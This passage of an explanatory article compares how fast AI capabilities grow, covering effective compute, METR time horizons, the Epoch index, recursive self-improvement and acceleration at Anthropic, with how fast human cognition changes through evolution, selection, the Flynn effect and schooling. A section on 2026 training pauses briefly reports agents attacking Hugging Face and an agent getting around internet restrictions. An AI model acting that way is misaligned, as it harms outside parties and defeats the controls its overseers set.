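Copies can still catch some of one another's mistakes if they have different information and instructions. In the Bun project, the reviewers saw only the code changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found that the code would release a piece of memory twice. The tests were a more independent check, since they could catch an error that no copy of Claude recognised.

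A false document that deceives one copy of a model will probably deceive many others. Human experts also share mistakes, particularly if they went to the same schools and read the same textbooks, but they differ more than copies with identical weights. A company that replaces a varied staff with one model may therefore lose some protection against error.

### Why deployed copies don't learn from experience

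The averaging Hinton describes happens during training. The weights usually stay fixed after that, so a copy that learns something from one customer can't pass it to the others by averaging. That would require continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from experience after it is deployed.

One obstacle is that a model can forget old knowledge as it learns new things. In the taxi example, the weight settled at 2.6 after the copies had seen both rides. If the model then trains only on the £3 ride, the weight moves to 3 and the prediction for the other ride rises from £5.20 to £6, further from the actual fare of £5. A large network has more room for new knowledge, but the same weights contribute to many skills, so training on a new job can damage old ones. Developers can mix old examples into the training, but this makes it more expensive.

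Safety testing is another obstacle, because developers test a particular set of weights before release, and the results may no longer apply if those weights change every day. Users could also teach the model false or dangerous things, and pooling everyone's experience could reveal one customer's secrets to another. Giving each customer separate weights would reduce that risk, but a server could then no longer use one set of weights for all its users, which is part of the reason extra copies are cheap to run.

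Most agents rely on written memory instead. An agent can save a file with a user's preferences, the state of a project or a lesson from a failed attempt, and another copy can read it later. Sumner's translation guide served this purpose for the whole Bun project. People can inspect, correct and delete such notes, which is much harder with weights. But notes take up space in the context window and hold only what somebody thought to write down.

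These files also bring back the low bandwidth that Hinton says limits how people share knowledge. A 2,000-token file contains about 7,500 bits, no matter how much the agent that wrote it had seen. A new copy that reads the file is more like a new employee with a good handover note than a colleague who has done the job for a year.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said at a conference in Shanghai in September 2025 that AI would need continual learning, "which we don't yet have", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). An undated page by the software company Workday quotes Hinton as saying that current models also lack "fast weights", temporary changes in connection strength that help the brain store recent information.

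Evidence from 2026 suggests more progress in memory than in continual learning. For example, OpenAI's context management greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing the model's weights. Developers can also train the next version of a model on records of how people used the last one. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, and people were using GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Less than three months is a short time to retrain an entire workforce, but a human employee can remember a mistake the next day.

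## What drives growth in AI capability and what limits it

Some of the advantages of software provide only a one-time gain. A model that has already trained on most of the useful text on the internet gains little from training on it again, and once a model is connected to a company's database, that work is finished. Other advantages can keep growing as long as someone funds them. Manufacturers make more and better chips, researchers find more efficient ways to train models, people and programs produce new training data, and AI systems do some of the research.

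Continuing growth often consists of many one-time gains. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants took 82 steps to cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Each step worked only once and made training about 4% faster on average, and together they made it 33 times faster.

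Growth in AI capability depends on whether researchers find new gains as fast as they use up the old ones. Some sources of gains run out quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel, a low-level program that does arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% efficiency, programmers can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also think that better filtering of pre-training text is probably a one-time boost.

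### Effective compute

If *T* is the computing power that goes into training a model and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, then

effective compute = *A* × *T*.

*A* triples when a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, and that algorithms for pre-training have become about 3 times as efficient each year. Using the higher figure for compute,

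5 × 3 = 15 times a year.

At this rate, effective compute grows 225-fold in two years, so a one-time gain soon becomes small in comparison. Toolformer's tools improved its performance about as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, and effective compute grows that much in about 13 months.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, partly because some cover only pre-training and others cover the whole process of making a model:

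| What the estimate covers | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute if training compute grows 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5 times | 7.5 times |
| Pre-training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 12.5 times |
| Pre-training, earlier estimate | 3 times | 15 times |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 17.5 times |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10 times | 50 times |

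Growth over three years is about 420 times on the lowest estimate and 125,000 times on the highest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a different method, inferring efficiency from benchmark scores. Its estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

Much less is known about the models of 2026, because there are few public figures for training compute after 2024. If outsiders don't know how much computing power went into a model, they can't tell how much of its improvement came from better algorithms. There is a longer record for one task, training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The training time needed fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

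### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures what a model can do, whereas effective compute measures what goes into it. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate.

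Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these results:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

A 12-hour horizon means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours. The model itself may need far less time.

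METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days on average since GPT-2, a 3.6-fold increase each year. Growth has since been faster. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

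The most recent horizons are the least certain. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. The November update added much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their human completion times as estimates.

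Critics object to how people use the measure. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks cover only software development and that 50% success is a low bar that does not measure reliability. The horizon is much shorter when METR requires 80% success, at about 4 hours instead of at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the human times came from a small, unrepresentative group. He also quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

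These objections cast more doubt on the length of the horizon than on its growth rate. If the test tasks are ten times easier than real work, the true horizon is much shorter, but it could still double at the same speed. The trend is misleading only if the gap between test tasks and real work changes as models improve.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a broader range of tests. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so a single benchmark can't show a long trend. Ho and colleagues' method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, and a model's expected score depends on both. If two models took different tests but a third took both, the third model's results link the two tests.

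The scale has no natural zero. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index, explains that two models anchor it, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are therefore meaningful. Older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new models and benchmarks.

The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which warns that the earliest data are very uncertain. The change came at about the time developers began training models to reason step by step before they answer. From September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score rose by 14 points a year, while models without this training improved by only 6 (Epoch AI). Learning to train reasoning models was arguably a one-time discovery, but developers have kept improving the method for two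 years.

The index fits the earlier calculation fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. If better algorithms help as much as the equivalent amount of compute, a 15-fold increase in effective compute each year should add nearly 18 points, compared with the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI measured. This is only a rough check, because the 15-point estimate also comes from Epoch AI's data.

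### Why these scales don't work for people

Nobody has given people the full set of tests behind the index, so human cognition has no starting score. Comparing 14 points a year for AI with 0 for humans therefore does not show that AI is pulling away from the human brain. Averaging specialists' scores would not solve the problem, because a model that does fairly well in fifty subjects is hard to compare with a person who is excellent in one.

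The time horizon has a different problem. It measures tasks in hours of human work, so it makes little sense to use it to measure people. The amount of work people do in an hour can also change. If programmers with better tools finish an eight-hour task in four hours, METR would record a shorter horizon for the same model when it timed people again.

For the same models, the index rises in roughly a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling about every four months. As Chalmers warned, whether that counts as steady or explosive progress depends on the units.

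### When improvement speeds up improvement

Growth could change character if AI systems do much of the research that improves them. A standard model from the economics of innovation describes how:

*Ȧ*/*A* = *A*^(−*β*) · *R*^*λ*.

*A* is again the efficiency of the algorithms, *Ȧ* is how fast it is rising, and *Ȧ*/*A* is its growth rate. *R* is research input, which includes researchers, computing power for experiments and AI systems. *λ* measures how much extra research input helps. If *λ* is 0.5, quadrupling research input doubles the growth rate. *β* measures how much harder progress becomes as the easy ideas run out. If *β* is 0.5, the same research input produces half the growth rate once *A* has quadrupled.

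If *R* stays the same, growth slows down. If companies increase *R* at a steady rate by hiring people and buying chips, *A* settles into steady exponential growth. The third possibility is that better algorithms produce better AI researchers, so *R* grows along with *A*. In the simplest case *R* = *A*, and the equation becomes

*Ȧ*/*A* = *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

The growth rate then rises with *A* only if *λ* is greater than *β*. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if *β* is greater, it slows down. Small differences matter a lot after several doublings:

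| *λ* − *β* | First doubling of *A* | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 year | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1 year | 3.5 years | 20 years |

In the first row, every doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. This is the mathematical version of Good's intelligence explosion. No real process can continue like that forever, and *λ* and *β* would probably change along the way. But the model shows that AI systems doing research can sustain accelerating growth only if their contribution grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

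### How strong the feedback is

Setting *R* = *A* is a strong assumption, because doubling an algorithm's efficiency doesn't double the research a company does. If *R* instead grows in proportion to *A*^*φ*, growth accelerates only if *λφ* > *β*, or equivalently (*λ*/*β*) × *φ* > 1.

Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues make a rough estimate of both parts. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year while the research input also tripled, so they put *λ*/*β* at 1. For *φ*, they use two steps. Increasing algorithmic efficiency by 1% raises capability by about 0.065 points on the index, and each additional point raises research productivity by an unknown fraction *x*. So *φ* is 6.5*x*, and the condition becomes

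1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1, or *x* > 0.15.

Feedback would sustain an acceleration if each point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. One point is, for example, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, which implies a gain of about 9% per point. That is a little over half the required 15%, and the researchers think the staff probably overestimated the benefit.

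This is the most careful public calculation, but different inputs could change its conclusion. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, *λ*/*β* rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the survey's 9%. Research input may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is increasing. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

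The equation also leaves out money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to build still better models. This economic loop adds to the one through algorithms, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower.

An acceleration could also be brief, because Amdahl's law applies to algorithms too. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If that part becomes 100 times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes about twice as efficient and then progress stalls.

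### Evidence from inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but people still supervised the work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. At that time, the company had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

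METR soon reached a stronger conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), finding that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

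METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by helping human researchers rather than replacing them. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

There are several reasons for caution:

- The estimate depends on the method. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.
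- The earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.
- The acceleration is clear only when the analysis includes unreleased models, as Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges, although he considers the finding alarming.
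- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, who replied that the details might help others go faster. That is a plausible reason, but it means outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

Faster progress also doesn't prove that the feedback has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models research feedback against rising difficulty and shows that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. Feedback can also become self-sustaining before anyone sees progress accelerate.

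Individual productivity is a poor guide to the speed of a company. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the figure were right, a company with AI speeding up about half of its work would progress only 1.9 times as fast.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. METR had already found it plausible that models from July had crossed it (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's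 Risk Report*, 2026).

OpenAI has published more detail about everyday research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, the company estimates how often agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Even so, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months.

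These figures show fast improvement, but they also suggest that the 50% horizon on real research tasks is about two hours, well below the working week in METR's tests. At 80% success, Naam puts the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague requests and broken tools, and at 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR timed. Naam thinks the gap is also growing, which is a more serious objection because it concerns the trend.

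AI agents also made modest gains in the NanoGPT speedrun. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain in speed. Agents could spend up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. At that rate, people would have achieved either gain for less than $4,000. However, the agents had to start from a version that people had already improved 78 times, and newer models may do better.

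### Finite human text

The supply of human writing grows much more slowly than computing power. Qwen3's training set had about 36 trillion tokens. If the world's usable text came to ten times that amount and training sets doubled every year, developers would run out in just over three years. Some researchers, such as Beren Millidge, argue that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. If they are right, a shortage of text could slow that progress too.

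Developers can also produce training data without human authors. In reinforcement learning, a model uses computing power to learn from its own attempts at a problem, and AI systems can help design new problems. Better algorithms can also get more out of the same text, since children learn a language from far fewer words. A shortage of text will probably change what developers train on rather than stop progress, but reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer.

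### Computing power for experiments

AI research needs computers as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and similar work. If AI agents come up with ten times as many ideas but the company has the same number of chips, most of the ideas have to wait to be tested.

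The usual reply is that better researchers can discard bad ideas earlier, test the rest on small models and use less computing power per experiment. No one knows how far this can go. One attempt to measure how well research labour can substitute for experimental computing was inconclusive.

Small experiments may also miss important improvements. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

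*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is capability. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles *C* from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more computing power. They also offer a more optimistic explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips each year. If chips became scarce, they would have a reason to look for other methods.

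### Slow physical experiments

Some results take time however clever the researcher is. If patients have to take a drug for two years before doctors can tell whether it works, an AI system that designs the drug in a day still has to wait. AI research has delays too, since a large training run takes weeks or months.

This limit constrains AI research less than medicine, because most AI experiments run entirely on computers. Laboratories can also run more experiments at once, and simulations can replace some of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate first, with progress rapid in mathematics and software but slow in messier fields.

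### Chips, power and money

Training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4 to 5 times a year, while total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. If both trends continued, with training compute growing 5 times a year, the largest run's share of the world's capacity would grow about 1.5 times a year. If the largest run used 1% of that capacity today, the largest run in about 11 years would need all of it.

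Money would probably run short sooner. AI companies' revenue has about tripled each year, and at that rate $100 billion would grow to exceed the world economy's annual output within seven years. Data centres also need electricity and planning permission. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

None of these limits has to slow progress immediately. METR saw no major obstacle at Anthropic to further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times. Better algorithms also reduce the hardware needed for a given capability. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of fifteenfold. On the earlier estimate, the capabilities index would then rise by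 about 7 points a year. Progress would be even slower if finding better algorithms requires bigger experiments.

### Tasks without clear feedback

Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check an answer. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because the result may not be clear for months and experts may disagree about it.

METR's November update included tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Good judgment about what to study is an important part of AI research, so this weakness could hold back the feedback loop as well as the rest of the economy.

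Progress on tasks with clear answers may still carry over to tasks without them. A model that has practised on thousands of research projects with measurable results may learn something about which projects are promising. Narrow systems might also discover a way to learn efficiently from a few examples, which would help where feedback is scarce. Whether this will happen is uncertain, and results on ordinary coding tests can't settle it.

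### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also choose to slow down. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around internet restrictions, it announced a wider pause in training its most capable models. Anthropic also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

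On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported this, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and US President Donald Trump opposed it. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace during the same months. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encouraging its competitors to do the same.

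Short pauses have little effect on an exponential trend. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and all progress stops for two weeks, the horizon is only about 8% shorter than it would have been. Pauses of a year or more would matter much more, but they would probably require an agreement or a law, because a company that stops alone can lose its lead.

### Fast and slow forecasts

If METR's trend continues, the time horizon would grow from a working week to a working year in fewer than six doublings. That would take about 20 months at the current rate, reaching a working year in mid-2028, or about three years at the older rate of 196 days per doubling.

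Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, though he says the estimates may be wrong or obstacles may appear. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies know their own models well, but they also have a commercial interest in people believing that those models will soon be extremely capable.

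Other forecasters have expected much slower change. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against the more cautious forecasts, at least for one company and for tasks that are easy to check.

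Naam's figures for real work are the best argument for a slower forecast. If the gap between benchmarks and real work is constant, even a hundredfold gap delays the forecast by only about seven doublings, or roughly two years at the current pace. But if the horizon on real work grows more slowly than the horizon on benchmarks, extrapolations from METR's chart will overestimate performance on real work by more each year.

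Business leaders expect even less. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. They could be right about their own firms even if AI research speeds up, because a model that can train its successor faster isn't necessarily better at running a hospital or a building site.

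## How fast human cognition changes

Researchers measure doubling times on AI benchmarks in months, but unaided human cognition mostly changes over decades or much longer. The speed depends on the cause. Evolution takes many generations, schooling can raise test scores within one childhood, and a stimulant works within hours but wears off.

Most of the evidence comes from IQ tests. Test makers set the average score at 100 points and the standard deviation at 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Researchers can use IQ points to compare different causes of change in people, but nobody can convert them into METR's hours or Epoch AI's index points.

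### Three million years of brain growth

The earliest hominins, the first apes on the branch that led to humans, had brains of about 350 millilitres. The human average reached 1,499 millilitres in the late Paleolithic, about seven million years later, and has since fallen, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*.

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) used 233 fossils spanning 3.19 million years to estimate how fast brain size increased. Brain size increased by about 13 standard deviations over 127,600 generations of 25 years, or roughly 0.0001 standard deviations per generation.

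Brain size can change much faster over short periods than over long ones. Gingerich infers typical changes of 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, more than a thousand times the long-term rate, but the increases and decreases largely cancelled out. He finds two periods of sustained growth, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, each after a long period with little change. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, instead find gradual growth within each species, faster in later species. In both accounts, the trend was too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

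Brain size is also a poor measure of cognition. It is only weakly related to test scores among living people, and a fossil skull can't show how the neurons inside it were connected.

### The breeder's equation

Geneticists use the breeder's equation to estimate how quickly selection can change a trait:

*R* = *h*² × *S*.

*S* is the parents' average for a trait, weighted by how many children each has, minus the average for their whole generation. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents can pass on. *R* is the resulting change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

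An extreme, hypothetical case shows roughly how fast selection could work. If only people with above-average IQ scores had children, the parents' average would be about 12 points above the population's. With a heritability of 0.5,

*R* = 0.5 × 12 = 6 points.

With 29 years between generations, that is about 2 points a decade. Real selection is far weaker, because the average parent is very close in intelligence to the average person. Heritability also depends on the population and its environment, so it is not fixed at 0.5.

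### Selection in Iceland

Selection on genes related to education is measurable in modern populations. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied the DNA of 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. They gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The score explained only 3.74% of the variation in years of education.

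Women with a score one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children, compared with an average of 2.84, and had their first child about seven months later. A mother passes on half of her genes, so the women's contribution to the change in the average score was

(−0.084/2)/2.84 ≈ −0.015 standard deviations per generation.

The men's contribution was about −0.010. After allowing for the length of a generation and for people with high scores having children later, Kong and colleagues calculated a fall of about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. This fits the data well, as the scores of people born since 1940 fell by about 0.012 per decade.

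In a smaller group who had taken IQ tests, one standard deviation on the polygenic score corresponded to 3.8 IQ points. The decline is therefore 0.038 points a decade, or one point in about 260 years. Because the score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, Kong and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that all the genes involved would produce a decline of 0.30 points a decade. That assumes the unmeasured genes affect IQ and family size in a similar way to the measured ones.

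Selection may work differently in other countries. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a Swedish study in which men with higher test scores had more children. In Estonia, selection on education ran in opposite directions for men and women, according to *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*. However, comparing people's number of children by schooling or test scores can give a different result from comparing it by DNA. Icelandic men with more schooling had slightly more children, but those with higher polygenic scores had fewer.

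### The Flynn effect and its reversal

Intelligence test scores rose much faster in the twentieth century than selection could explain. Two large meta-analyses cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* put the increase at about 3 points a decade. This increase is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. The genetic decline extrapolated by Kong and colleagues would have lowered scores at a tenth of that rate.

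The increase has not continued everywhere. One review found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Reason magazine reports that the average score of Norwegian military conscripts rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Both the rise and the fall were about 2 points a decade.

Some researchers blamed the decline in Norwegian IQ scores on less able parents having more children. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) describes a test of this idea that compared brothers. Full brothers draw their genes from the same two parents, so being born later in the decline doesn't give a younger brother worse genes. If this explanation were right, average scores would fall across the population but not from older to younger brothers.

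But *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) found the same rise, turning point and decline in IQ scores among brothers as in the population. This is strong evidence that the main cause was environmental. A simple comparison of brothers showed a smaller decline than the one across families, and the two matched only after Bratsberg and Rogeberg adjusted for changes in birth-order effects, missing scores and the tendency of very high or low scorers to have brothers closer to the average.

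The study doesn't identify what changed in the environment. It also can't rule out a genetic effect as small as the one in Iceland, because an effect that small would be hard to detect alongside a change of 2 points a decade.

### Whether people became more intelligent

Higher test scores don't necessarily mean that people have become better at thinking in general. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common general ability, or *g*. Scores can rise on particular tests without a matching rise in *g*.

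*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) reports that average IQ test scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between abilities weakened. American data cited in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* show gains in abstract reasoning and vocabulary but losses in rote calculation and spatial ability. People may be specialising in the skills their schools and jobs require.

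Some of the recent losses may also come from the tests. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that researchers attributed Norway's decline in arithmetic and vocabulary partly to people relying on digital tools to calculate and partly to outdated words in the test. If so, people got worse at unaided arithmetic because they rarely needed to do it.

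Outdated questions can't explain every decline in test scores. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found that scores for reasoning about shapes fell, even though the test measured the same ability throughout. The study covered one kind of reasoning, in one country and a narrow age range.

The Flynn effect shows that unaided cognition can grow noticeably within a few decades without genetic change, and that this growth can stop.

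### What a year of school adds

Schooling raises test scores more than any other deliberate method, and its effect is better documented. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* describes a 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob that combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. The meta-analysis found a gain of about 1 to 5 IQ points per additional year of education.

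The estimates vary with the stage of education and the research method. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the three averages:

| Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|
| Starting school a year earlier | 5.23 points |
| An extra year of basic education | 2.06 points |
| An extra year of higher education | 1.20 points |

The first two estimates come from natural experiments. Children born just before and just after a school's entry cut-off date are nearly the same age but differ by a year of schooling. Raising the school leaving age creates another natural experiment. When Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, average IQ rose (*Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*).

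The estimate for higher education is weaker because people choose whether to go to university. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing people who had the same test score when they were younger, but a single test is imprecise. Someone who scored below their ability on the first test is likely to score higher on the second with or without a degree. Because able people are also more likely to get degrees, some of this improvement can be mistaken for an effect of university. The estimated effect shrinks when researchers account for the first test's imprecision.

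It is also unclear whether school improves general cognitive ability (*g*). Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people tested at ages 11 and 70. Education was linked to better performance on specific skills, with no sign that the improvement came through *g*. These skills are still valuable, and most jobs depend on them.

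If each year of schooling adds 2 IQ points and average schooling rose by a year each decade, schooling would account for about two thirds of the Flynn effect. Schooling can't keep rising like that, because people would spend ever more of their working lives in education. Countries where most children already stay in school until 18 have already made much of this gain.

### Drugs, stimulation and training

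Stimulants have small effects on cognition in healthy adults. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues pooled single-dose experiments and found average gains of about 0.2 standard deviations for methylphenidate (Ritalin) and 0.1 for modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, but no reliable benefit from amphetamine. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would be 3 points on the IQ scale, but this gain was on tasks such as recall and sustained attention, and it lasted only while the drug was active.

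Results for brain stimulation are inconsistent. The most common method is to pass a weak electric current through the scalp. In 2015, Horvath and colleagues found no reliable effect of a single session on healthy people's cognition, but others have found small improvements on particular tasks.

Training improves what people practise but has little effect on anything else. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme found that people who trained their working memory improved on similar memory tasks, but did not improve on intelligence tests compared with people who did some other kind of training.

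None of these methods can keep improving cognition. A second dose does not double the effect of the first, and too much of a stimulant can make thinking worse.

### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos, and some companies calculate polygenic scores for them. If parents choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence, the expected gain over a random choice is

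gain = *E*(*n*) × *r* × *s*.

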